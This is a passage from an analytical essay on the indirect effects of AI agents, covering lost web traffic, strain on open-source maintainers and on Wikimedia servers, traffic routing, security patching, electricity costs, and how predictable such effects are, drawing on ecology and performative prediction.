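The Foundation blames both AI and social media, where younger people increasingly look for information. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) tried to isolate the effect of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places among its search results. Google introduced them at different times in different countries, so the researchers compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. According to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, they estimated that the summaries reduced visits from search engines by about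 5%. Google disputes the measure they used. If the estimate is right, AI Overviews probably explain only part of the 8% fall, because many page views don't come from searches.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the total number of active editors has also kept falling, with steep drops in new accounts and in editors of Wikipedias in emerging languages. The Foundation connects the decline with AI because people who never see a link to Wikipedia are unlikely to start editing it. This is plausible, but the trends do not establish it. An unusually large number of people opened accounts during the pandemic, so registrations would probably have fallen anyway.

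### Clicks to publishers

People click less often when Google shows an AI Overview. In the browsing data that *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses, they clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. But Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview, and it might choose simple questions that would have led to few clicks anyway.

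Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a random group of 374, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 people saw Google as usual. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

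| Searches | Clicks per search, summaries shown | Clicks per search, summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google did not produce a summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Summaries therefore reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% when they appeared. A revised version that Agarwal (2026) presented in July reports a 39.8% reduction. In searches without a summary, the extension had nothing to hide, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page.

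The 38% loss applies only to searches for which Google produced a summary, about 42% of the total. Based on the figures in the table, clicks across all searches fall by about 16%. The loss would grow if Google showed summaries more often, since people in the experiment did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

People who lost the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. This suggests the summaries do little for users, although a survey could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. The participants used desktop computers, so the result may not hold for phones. Two weeks is too short to show how publishers respond.

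The remaining 295 participants were assigned to AI Mode, in which Google answers in a conversation. Those who kept using it clicked through to websites much less than people using ordinary search, but many left the study or found ways around the extension, so the result is only suggestive. An agent that reads websites for its user might send publishers even fewer visitors.

Some sites have closed or shrunk. PPC Land reports that Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, shut down after 21 years. Bauer Media announced that it would close a German digital subsidiary with 160 employees, citing the loss of clicks to AI Overviews as one of three causes. These cases show that losing visitors can contribute to closures, but not how many sites would have survived without AI.

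### Coding agents and open-source software

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and most new programs include open-source packages. Many maintainers of these packages benefit when users read the documentation, report bugs or ask questions in public. Some of those users later hire the maintainer or buy a paid version. A coding agent can choose and install a package without its user learning the package's name.

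Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, model what happens when people build software with AI agents. A developer in the model bears the cost of writing a package before she knows how good it will be. She then decides whether to publish it, knowing that publishing adds a fixed cost for documentation and upkeep. She earns a reward for each person who uses the package directly, but nothing for those who use it through an agent.

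For example, if upkeep costs $10,000 a year and each direct user is worth $1, a package needs 10,000 users to be worth publishing. If 70% of people switch to agents, it needs about 33,000 in total. Most packages never become that popular, so many developers would stop publishing. The remaining packages would pick up some users from those that disappeared, and agents would make new packages cheaper to write, but in the model these gains are too small to make up for the lost rewards.

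Users gain from agents but lose from having fewer packages. Koren and colleagues write the average user's benefit as

$$U=\bar q\,u\,m^{1/\sigma}$$

where q̄ is the average quality of packages, u is how useful each one is at a given quality, m is the number of packages, and σ is how easily one package can replace another. Suppose σ is 3, agents increase u by 25%, and half the packages disappear. The benefit changes by a factor of 1.25 × 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.99, so users end up slightly worse off even if average quality stays the same. In the model quality also falls, because fewer developers take the risk of writing a package in the first place.

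The paper's main example is Tailwind CSS, a popular package for designing web pages. Its creator said in 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people were using it than ever. *Coding Alone*, a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, similarly found that developers' output had become less closely linked to their participation in public discussion and review. This supports the idea that agents replace public engagement, but it does not show that maintainers lose income.

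The most serious objection is that many maintainers do not depend on this kind of attention. A company that pays an engineer to maintain a package its own products need still has that reason to pay when agents install the package. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that large enterprises account for over 69% of spending on open-source services. Their result also reverses if only professional programmers use agents and everyone else still uses the software directly. Agents then make packages easier to write without reducing the rewards, so developers publish more and better ones.

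The model is therefore most convincing for small projects that no company supports. Koren and colleagues calculate that other kinds of payment could sustain open source, but only if maintainers earned almost as much per user as they do now. Attention from agents does not always help, as curl's maintainers found when AI-written reports took up their time.

### What later agents might lack

AI models have become much better at programming while the number of questions posted on Stack Overflow has collapsed. Koren and colleagues report that the best model solved about 2% of the real software problems in SWE-bench in 2024, and that a newer one solved 74% by early 2026. Scores can also rise because models have seen the problems before. Still, there is little sign so far that the loss of public questions has held developers back. Agents can read a package's code and documentation, run the program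 and see what goes wrong.

They may have more trouble with knowledge that people gain only from experience. For example, a database might lose records only when two particular versions of it run together. If the first engineer to discover this tells only her AI assistant, the company that runs the assistant may be able to learn from the conversation, but its competitors cannot. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that this gives the leading AI companies an advantage. Smaller developers and people who search the web for themselves may therefore be the first to suffer from the last step of the loop.

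### Blocking, licensing and charging

Website owners can ask AI companies' programs to stay away, usually in a text file called robots.txt. Programs can ignore the file, so some owners also use technical blocks. Blocking makes most sense for a site with information that nobody else has. If a recipe site blocks agents, they can find a similar recipe elsewhere, and the site loses any visitors who would have followed a link from the agent's answer. It is harder for owners to keep their content out of Google's summaries, and British competition authorities have suggested that publishers should be able to opt out of them.

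Other owners sell access. The Wikimedia Foundation has signed new customers for its paid service, and Stack Overflow made an agreement with OpenAI in 2024. According to PPC Land, Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing and $549 million from advertising in one quarter. Stack Overflow has less to sell, because its licences already let others reuse its posts and few people are writing new ones.

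Charging for each visit, as Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl allows, works best when agents fetch a page every time they use it to answer someone. Suppose a publisher earns one cent from each human reader. If an agent fetches the page once in place of each reader, a fee of one cent per visit replaces the lost income. But if an AI company copies the page once and uses it to answer 500 people who would have read it, the fee would have to be $5.

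These payments go to the site's owner, not to the volunteers who write the pages on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. The money can keep the servers running, but it does not give experts a reason to answer strangers' questions.

### Who else the restrictions keep out

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes a rapid decline of the "AI data commons", the pool of public material that anyone can use to build AI systems. It appeared two years before Cloudflare's default blocks on agents, so it cannot show how much such measures have added to the decline.

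Restrictions aimed at large AI companies can also affect people who don't draw visitors away from websites. A rule that blocks every automated program also blocks web archives and researchers studying how news sites covered an election. If websites charged a tenth of a cent per page, collecting a billion pages would cost $1 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford but a university department or a new company probably could not. The restrictions could then protect the largest AI companies from competition, especially those that copied the pages while they were still free.

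Site owners can reduce the harm by giving archives and researchers free access. They need a reliable way to identify visitors, because a commercial program can pretend to be an archive, just as the bots on Wikipedia pretended to be people. Exceptions for archives are particularly important for struggling sites. A site that is losing readers to AI has good reason to block automated visitors, but if it shuts down before an archive has copied it, its pages may disappear.

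## Load, congestion and security work on shared infrastructure

AI agents and people often need the same roads, servers, engineers and electricity. When agents use more of these, other users may have to wait longer or pay more. The evidence on roads comes from navigation apps, which only suggest routes, and from experiments in which language models chose between two roads. The evidence on websites mostly concerns programs that collect training data for AI models.

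### A shortcut that slows everyone

In Braess's example, a shortcut between two narrow roads lengthens the trip from 65 minutes to 80 when all 4,000 drivers take it. The table shows what happens if only some do and the rest split evenly between the original routes.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Trip by the shortcut | Trip by an original route | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 min | 65 min |
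| 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |
| 1,000 | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 2,000 | 60 min | 75 min | 67.5 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | – | 80 min |

The shortcut helps slightly overall if 500 drivers use it and does harm if more than 1,000 do. But it is always the quicker choice for each driver, so no one has a reason to avoid it once 500 others are using it. Drivers who stay on the original routes have slower trips from the start, because every car on the shortcut adds traffic to a narrow road they use.

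If each agent looked for its own user's fastest route, they would all choose the shortcut. A planner directing all 4,000 drivers would send only 500 that way, perhaps a different 500 each day.

Closing a road can speed up traffic, as happened around Seoul's Cheonggye Expressway after the city removed it. Braess's paradox may explain this, but some drivers may also have stopped making the trip.

### Navigation apps and local streets

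*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a simulation of Salt Lake City traffic to estimate that the app cut its users' travel time by 6.5%, and by 12.5% for users whose route it changed. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, used traffic data from the pandemic and expected the app to reduce emissions even more once congestion returned.

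The benefits of navigation apps may not hold if most drivers use one. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated city traffic using route suggestions from Google Maps, TomTom and two other services. In heavy traffic, the apps reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank, vanished or reversed as more drivers did. Braess's paradox describes a similar effect on travel times, in which a new shortcut can slow everyone down when many drivers take it.

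Some of the extra traffic ends up on streets that planners did not intend for it. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) modelled the San Francisco Bay Area with every driver rerouting around jams. About 7,000 kilometres of local roads received more traffic in the morning peak, but three-quarters of that length got fewer than six extra vehicles. Local roads in San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, Oakland and Fremont gained far more, an average of 70 vehicles. Rerouting also caused congestion on 110 kilometres of local roads that were not congested without it.

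In the same simulation, slow reactions seem to cause much of the delay. When drivers followed routes calculated in advance so that none could do better by switching alone, they lost about half as much time as when they kept reacting to jams. Better forecasts could therefore help even if every app still served only its own user.

Evidence from real streets is weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) describes apps sending commuters through the steep side streets of Sherman Oaks, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* reports similar complaints from small French towns. Local authorities have responded by closing streets, lowering speed limits and banning turns. These cases show that the problem occurs, but not how much traffic the apps cause overall.

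Traffic on Britain's minor roads grew by 26% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 12% on major roads. In *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, Metz (2022) thinks navigation apps are the most likely main cause, because they let drivers use back roads that only locals used to know.

Metz thinks delivery and trade vans are too small a share of traffic to explain the growth. But vans made up 15% of traffic on urban minor roads in 2019, after growing by 49% since 2010. If all traffic on those roads grew by 26%, vans account for roughly a quarter of the increase. Measurement is also a problem, because the government's original sample of minor roads showed growth of only 6%, and the higher figure appeared after a larger count in new places. Metz suggests checking whether traffic grew most on minor roads next to congested main roads, which would be a much better test of his explanation.

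Apps can also draw local traffic onto roads built for long journeys. After the government widened part of the M25, London's orbital motorway, traffic grew so much that speeds were no higher after the first year. Metz suspects that apps showed local drivers they could save a few minutes by using the motorway, although traffic counts cannot confirm this.

The best field evidence is about how apps could reduce congestion. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month Google experiment in ten American cities. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each city if another route took about as long. On other days, it worked as usual. The change affected fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches and 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that received the diverted cars.

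People who did not use the app benefited too. Google is reporting on its own product, and the gains are small, but comparing days with and without the change makes other explanations less likely. The results cover driving speeds and fuel, not the effects on residents of streets that gained traffic.

### Agents that receive the same warning

AI agents might crowd onto one road even when they are trying to avoid a crowd. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 agents choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. All the agents ran on the same small GPT model. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip lasts

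$$20+80\,\frac{n}{N}\ \text{minutes}$$

so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent knew how long its own last five trips had taken, and the researchers told it to consider how others might react to the same information. They then varied the daily message.

| Message to all agents | Typical average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min |
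| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 min |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min |

Without a message, almost every agent switched roads each day to escape the last jam and created a new one. The tip alone split the agents almost evenly. When the researchers added the warning, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road to avoid a predicted rush to the other, which never came. The warning was a self-defeating prediction of the kind Merton described. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

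Human-only groups stayed close to an even split, with or without the warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, close to the 80 and 40 minutes they would have taken if every agent had used one road and every person the other. The agents' choices therefore indirectly benefited people without agents, but would have lengthened trips for the agents' own users.

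Warning only some of the agents helped. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when every agent saw the previous day's travel times, 65 when five of them got the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 got it. Google's experiment also worked by redirecting only a small share of drivers.

The lasting jam depended on the model and its settings. Claude Haiku and Gemini models also became less likely to follow the tip after the warning, but did not settle on one road. With its reasoning mode on, the GPT model did not fully settle on one road either. Real navigation agents could also see live traffic, though travel times alone may not be enough to prevent a jam. When Ezaki and colleagues added the previous day's travel times to the warning, trips still averaged 86 minutes.

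### Why automated visits cost websites more

A large website keeps copies of recently requested pages in caches on servers close to readers. When thousands of people read about the same news event, most get a copy from a cache. A program that works through every page on the site requests many that nobody has read for months, so the main data centres have to supply them.

Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that automated programs account for 35% of page views on Wikipedia and its sister projects but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. If both figures covered the same requests, an automated page view would be about 3.4 times as likely as a human one to be in that resource-intensive group. That ratio is only a rough guide, because programs also fetch data in ways that don't count as page views.

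Load from automated programs leaves Wikipedia with less capacity for sudden surges of readers, such as the one when the Vatican announced Pope Leo XIV's election on May 8, 2025. During such events, editors keep changing the article, so cached copies go out of date and the main data centres do more work just when the most people are reading. In a post republished by The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Wikimedia Foundation says that growing demand for images and video has reduced the room for these surges. Its bandwidth use has risen by 50% since January 2024, an increase it attributes largely to programs that collect images for AI models.

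Those programs gather training data, whereas an agent visits a site to complete a task for its user. But agents could have a similar effect if they read more widely than people do. Suppose serving a cached page takes a site one unit of work and serving any other page takes ten. A person comparing tents reads four popular reviews, which are cached, and one obscure review, which isn't, so the site does 14 units of work. Her agent reads 20 of each, which takes 220 units. The agent may do a better job for her, but the site could become slower for other readers.

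Small sites have much less capacity to spare. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a research database that was receiving about a million requests a day, or about 12 a second, by the end of September 2025. The database ran on a server with two processors. Pages timed out, and the server needed regular restarts.

The database's software kept every old version of each page and let visitors compare them. A page with 100 versions has 4,950 possible comparisons, so a program that follows every link can spend a very long time on material that almost no reader wants. Websites that host code are structured similarly, because programmers need to see how each file has changed. Petrillo and Müller report that automated programs also visit the bug tracker and code review site that Wikimedia's developers use.

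Coding agents could burden package registries, the services from which programmers download open-source components, by downloading the same files repeatedly. If an agent starts each task on an empty machine and installs the same 200 packages, it will make 200,000 downloads over 1,000 tasks. A programmer who kept the packages on her laptop would need only 200. The agent's operator could avoid most of these downloads by keeping copies, but has little reason to if the registry pays for them.

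### Who pays for limits on automated traffic

Websites can limit how many requests each visitor makes, but visitors are hard to identify. Suppose a site allows each internet address 100 pages a minute. A school where 300 pupils share one address could reach the limit during a lesson. A company that spreads its requests across 10,000 addresses could still collect a million pages a minute.

Wikimedia therefore gives higher request limits to programs that identify themselves. When it announced new limits in March 2026, about a third of the requests to its APIs, which programs use to fetch data, came from unidentified sources. Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, explains that anonymous programs would get the lowest limits, while bots approved by Wikipedia's volunteer communities would be exempt. Wikimedia acknowledged that the limits might slow a small number of tools run by volunteers.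 One volunteer developer objected that some of those tools do essential moderation work, and that he might have to spend a week adapting his own.

Programs that identify themselves honestly can still be blocked. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked*, a company says it had kept a copy of Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, up to date for several years. Around the end of 2025, measures against abusive traffic began to block its program, even though the program gave its name and a contact address as the rules required. Petrillo and Müller point out that anyone can use another program's name, so a site cannot trust every visitor that identifies itself.

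According to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation aims to halve the time its engineers spend fighting bots. It also aims to reserve some capacity so that people can still view popular images and videos, and to move more commercial bots to its paid service. Engineers could otherwise spend the time they now use for blocking on work for readers and editors, and traffic figures don't measure this loss.

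Some sites use a proof-of-work check instead. Before showing a page, the site sends the visitor's browser a puzzle that the browser can solve only by making many guesses, though the site can check the answer almost instantly. This makes visitors' browsers use computing time without requiring visitors to identify themselves.

The puzzle takes longer on slower devices. Suppose it takes a million guesses on average. A laptop that makes a million guesses a second solves it in one second, but an old phone that makes 100,000 takes ten. A company that collects a million pages at the laptop's speed needs about 278 hours of computing, which costs about $14 at 5 cents an hour. The check may stop a careless program, but it would do little to deter a company determined to get the pages. People who block scripts in their browsers, often for privacy, might not be able to open the pages at all.

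### More flaws to fix, and less time to fix them

AI agents also add to the work of keeping software secure. When agents find more flaws, as they have in curl, developers publish more patches, and every organisation that uses the software has to install them. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that banks, their technology suppliers, and energy and telecoms networks must do this quickly.

Publishing a patch can increase the risk to users who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs. If a bank's supplier releases a patch, a hospital that runs the same software is easier to attack until it installs the patch. Breeden noted that freely available AI models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced ones, so defenders with early access to the best models may not keep their advantage for long.

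But patches can break things, so many organisations test them first. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage if a hospital installs it immediately, and every two days of testing halve that chance. Each day of waiting adds a 0.1% chance of an attack that would do as much damage as an outage. If attackers start using AI to study patches, that daily chance rises to 0.3%.

| Days of testing | Chance of an outage | Total risk at 0.1% a day | Total risk at 0.3% a day |
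|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.70% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.65% | 1.45% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.73% | 1.93% |

Of these options, the hospital should test patches for four days when attackers are slow and install them immediately when attackers are fast. Skipping the test raises the chance that a patch causes an outage from 0.25% to 1%. If the number of patches also grows from 100 to 300 a year, the hospital can expect three outages a year instead of one every four years. Faster attackers therefore harm patients whose appointments are cancelled because of the extra outages, even if none of those attackers ever attacks the hospital.

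Breeden's example of a harmful update was one that the security company CrowdStrike released in 2024, which caused computer failures around the world. This routine update to security software had nothing to do with AI agents, so it shows how widely one faulty update can spread, but not that agents have made such failures more common.

Organisations could limit the damage by installing patches at different times. If a quarter of banks installed a patch each day, a fault would probably show up before it reached the rest. But the last group would be exposed to attack for three more days, and every bank would prefer to let others go first, so a regulator might have to set the order.

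Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous failures at several firms as more likely than before. She asked whether banks need completely separate backup systems, or ways to take over each other's basic services during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks have been able to do since 2022. These measures would also help after an ordinary technical failure, so their value does not depend on how much AI increases the number of attacks.

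### Electricity bills

AI agents run in data centres, which share power stations and lines with other customers. A new data centre can raise or lower those customers' bills, depending on how much the grid has to expand and who pays for the expansion.

Suppose a region's power stations and lines cost $1 billion a year, ignoring fuel, and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Customers have to pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost, so a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours pays $1,000 a year. Then a data centre adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of annual demand.

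| What the new demand requires | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Household pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the grid has room | 8.3 cents | $833 |
| $200 million a year of new equipment | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| $400 million a year of new equipment | 11.7 cents | $1,167 |

In the last case, the household would pay $333 less if the data centre's owner paid for all the new equipment. The owner might also agree to use less power on the few days when demand is highest, which could make some of the equipment unnecessary. But if the region built the equipment and the data centre then closed or never opened, the remaining customers would have to pay for it. Regulators can reduce that risk by requiring the owner to commit to payments in advance.

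Prices can also rise without any new equipment. If a region needs a more expensive power station to meet the extra demand, that station may set the price for every supplier in the market. An increase of 1 cent would then cost existing customers $100 million a year, much of it extra profit for power stations that were already running. Economists would count most of this as a transfer of money, but households would still have to pay it.

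To estimate AI's share of an increase in electricity bills, an analyst would have to separate AI from other data centre work, such as storing photos and streaming films. Fuel prices, storm repairs, old power lines, and electric cars and heating also affect bills. Suppose data centres cause half the growth in a region's electricity demand, and AI causes 60% of the growth in data centres' demand. AI then causes 30% of the region's growth in demand, but a smaller share of the increase in bills if fuel has also become more expensive.

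Sometimes no calculation can give a single figure for AI's share of a cost. Suppose a grid has 300 megawatts to spare, and AI and electric heating each add 250 megawatts of demand. The grid could supply either one alone, but together they require a new power station, and removing either would remove the need for it. A regulator can still split the cost between them, for example by charging each for the power it uses in the busiest hours.

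## Which indirect effects can be predicted

Predicting an indirect effect requires working out whether others will respond to an agent, and in which direction, by how much and when their responses will change the outcome. Answering one of these questions correctly may not help much with the next. Ecologists have tested how often they can predict the direction of an effect, and computer scientists have worked out what happens when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Few forecasts about AI agents are old enough to check.

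### Whether, which way, how much and when

Suppose a booking firm wants to know how its agents will affect couples who book by telephone. An experienced restaurant manager can tell the firm that restaurants will respond to bookings that no one turns up for. But restaurants might overbook, which would hurt callers, or they might help callers by keeping some tables for them, because people who phone are more likely to turn up.

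If restaurants both overbook and reserve tables for callers, whether callers gain or lose depends on the size of each response. Suppose the firm estimates that callers will lose five tables a night to overbooking and gain six from the reserved tables, for a net gain of one. If each estimate could be off by two, the result could be anything from a loss of three tables to a gain of five, so the firm would not know whether callers would be better off, even though it knew a good deal about each response.

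A forecast can also be right about an effect's direction but wrong about its size. Huang and Xiao correctly forecast that their simulated rental companies would raise the daily rate, but the rate rose less than half as much as they expected.

The direction of an effect can also change over time. In the first weeks, phantom bookings leave tables empty, so a couple who ring at the last minute may easily get one. Once restaurants start to overbook, they may turn the same couple away. A firm that measured only the first month would predict the wrong effect for the rest of the year.

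### Predicting direction in food webs

In the three-member food chain described earlier, changing one number was enough to turn a gain for the resource into a loss. Real food webs have many more numbers, and ecologists know most of them only roughly. In 1988, the ecologist Peter Yodzis found that when ecologists know the strength of each direct interaction only to within an order of magnitude, they often cannot tell whether a press perturbation will increase or decrease a species in the long term, or which interactions will have the largest effects. He also warned that observing an ecosystem briefly after the change is not a useful way to estimate the long-term result.

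Direction is hard to predict because a change in one species reaches another by many routes, and some routes raise its numbers while others lower them. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, tested a way to tell which predictions to trust. It requires only a list of who helps or harms whom, without any measurements of how strongly. If P routes push a species up and N push it down, the prediction gets the weight

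$$W=\frac{|P-N|}{P+N}$$

(Strictly, each item in the count is a route combined with the feedback among the species that the route leaves out.)

| Routes up | Routes down | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Dambacher and colleagues randomly assigned interaction strengths 5,000 times in 18 model communities of five or ten members, and checked how often the majority of routes gave the right direction. When the weight was above 0.5, meaning more than three-quarters of the routes agreed, the direction was generally right over 90% of the time. Below 0.5, the success rate fell quickly. Predictions of size were unreliable at any weight, because a few weak interactions were enough to make them wrong.

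The method also helps explain Yodzis's result. Dambacher and colleagues applied it to a food web Yodzis had studied, from Narragansett Bay in Rhode Island, and found that every weight was below 0.31 and the average was 0.10. At a weight of 0.10, about 55 routes push one way for every 45 that push the other, so it is not surprising that rough measurements could not determine the direction of the effect.

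*Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* (Novak, Wootton and colleagues, 2011) found that this uncertainty becomes a serious problem in networks with only about 25 links between pairs of species. At that size, ecologists need very good estimates of the links' strengths. Poor estimates were still better on average than knowing only which species help or harm which others.

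In a supplement, Novak (2011) reports how often the signs alone gave the right direction in 17 food webs. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Food web | Species or groups | Links | Directions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canton Creek | 108 | 707 | 60% |
| Chesapeake Bay | 33 | 71 | 56% |
| Bridge Brook Lake | 75 | 548 | 51% |
| Benguela | 29 | 196 | 50% |
| El Verde Rainforest | 156 | 1,508 | 50% |

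Ten of the 17 webs scored 50%, and none scored above 60%. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Canton Creek scored higher than Benguela despite having almost four times as many species. In a related test with rough estimates of link strength, the best results came from webs where more species had only one or two links. The links in these webs come from field studies, but their strengths are hypothetical, so "correct" means that a prediction agreed with a fully specified model rather than with changes observed in a real ecosystem.

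### Why a few strong links help

In *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, Iles and Novak (2016) got better predictions by basing the strengths of the links between species on the animals' body sizes. This produced a few strong links and many weak ones, a pattern ecologists also find in nature.

The strength of an indirect effect depends on the product of the strengths of the links along its route. If every link has a strength of 0.5, a route with three links carries an effect of 0.125, and five such routes together can outweigh a direct link. If most links have a strength of only 0.01, a route with three of these weak links carries an effect of 0.000001. The few strong links then determine the direction of most effects, and forecasters can ignore most long routes.

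With strengths like these, food webs with more links per species were more predictable. Accurately measuring just the strongest 5% of links improved the predictions further, especially in large webs with many links. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* similarly concludes that ecologists do not need to measure everything equally well. But Iles and Novak's predictions for large webs with few links per species were still only slightly better than a coin flip, and many real food webs seem to be like this. Ecologists may also have missed many of the weak links in those webs.

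These studies differ on whether to simplify models. Dambacher and colleagues suggest grouping a weakly connected species with similar ones, which makes a model's predictions firmer but loses detail. Iles and Novak warn that grouping species can make predictions worse, because it changes the mix of strong and weak links. Both could be right, since a simple model can give a clear answer that is wrong. The predictions of the two Flat Holm models differed in this way on the carnivore's effect on plants.

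Rough data are more useful for questions about a whole system. *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* found that order-of-magnitude estimates were good enough to predict whether a community would return to its steady state after a small disturbance, and whether the disturbance would grow first. According to *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability*, many complex communities can move further from their steady state before they return to it, so an observer who saw only the start would wrongly expect them not to return.

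No comparable tests exist for markets with AI agents. Effects that travel by opposing routes can offset each other in any network, but the prediction success rates come from food webs. A market might be easier to predict if one large buyer dominates it, or harder if firms change their suppliers every month.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

A food web does not react to an ecologist's forecast, but people may react to a forecast about themselves. Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), analysed this problem for machine-learning models. Let θ be the forecast, and let D(θ) be the pattern of outcomes after people have reacted to it. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data chooses

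$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta_t))$$

The next forecast is the one that would have had the smallest error on the outcomes that followed the previous forecast. Retraining settles when it produces the same forecast again. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point.

Suppose a website releases tickets every Friday and announces beforehand that it expects θ thousand people to try to buy them. Ten thousand people would try whatever the forecast, and a forecast of a rush makes more fans hurry, so the average turnout is 10 + eθ thousand, where e measures how strongly the forecast affects turnout. The website uses each week's turnout as the next week's forecast.

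| Week | Forecast, e = 0.5 | Turnout, e = 0.5 | Forecast, e = 1.2 | Turnout, e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| Later | 20 | 20 | keeps growing | keeps growing |

At a stable point, θ = 10 + eθ, so θ = 10/(1 − e). With e = 0.5 this is 20, and the gap between the forecast and 20 halves each week. With e = 1.2 the formula gives −50, which cannot be a number of people, and the forecasts move away from it. In reality, turnout would stop growing when the website ran out of fans. The model can therefore predict that a rush will build up, but not how large it will get.

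If fans avoid crowds, e is negative. With e = −0.5, successive forecasts are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and they eventually settle at about 6.7. Merton's self-defeating prediction is of this type, but here the website can find a forecast that stays accurate after people hear it.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out the general condition. Repeated retraining settles on a single stable point if

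$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how far outcomes move when the forecast moves by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best forecast, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the forecast or the data change. When the error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the ticket example. If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

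The website's operators cannot estimate e from years when they published no forecasts. This is a version of the Lucas critique. They have to publish some forecasts and observe what happens, or find someone who has already done so.

### Settling on a bad outcome

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can also settle on the worst available choice. Suppose an AI agent decides how many routes a bus company runs. Running θ routes costs θ²/2 thousand pounds a day, and each route earns 0.8θ thousand pounds a day, because more people give up their cars when buses go to more places. With 10 routes, each earns £8,000, and the company's profit is £80,000 − £50,000 = £30,000 a day.

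The agent assumes that each route will keep earning £8,000, in which case eight routes would make the most profit, £32,000, so it cuts two. But some passengers go back to their cars, each remaining route earns only £6,400, and the profit falls to £19,200. The agent retrains on the new figures and cuts again. Each cut looks right on the latest data, but the agent keeps cutting until there are no buses and no profit.

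The final forecast is perfectly accurate, because a company with no buses earns nothing. In this example ε is 0.8, so the condition for settling holds, but settling doesn't guarantee a good choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* shows that in an example of this kind, the stable point is the worst choice whenever ε is more than half of γ/β.

When reactions are weaker, a stable point can be close to the best choice, and *Performative Prediction* gives conditions that guarantee this. But a developer who knows only that the forecasts have stopped changing cannot tell which case applies, so the bus company would have to try adding routes to find out.

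### Three limits on prediction

The ticket and bus examples each have one forecaster, but a market may have many agents trying to predict one another. Trivedi and colleagues give three arguments that a developer cannot solve this problem by building a better predictor.

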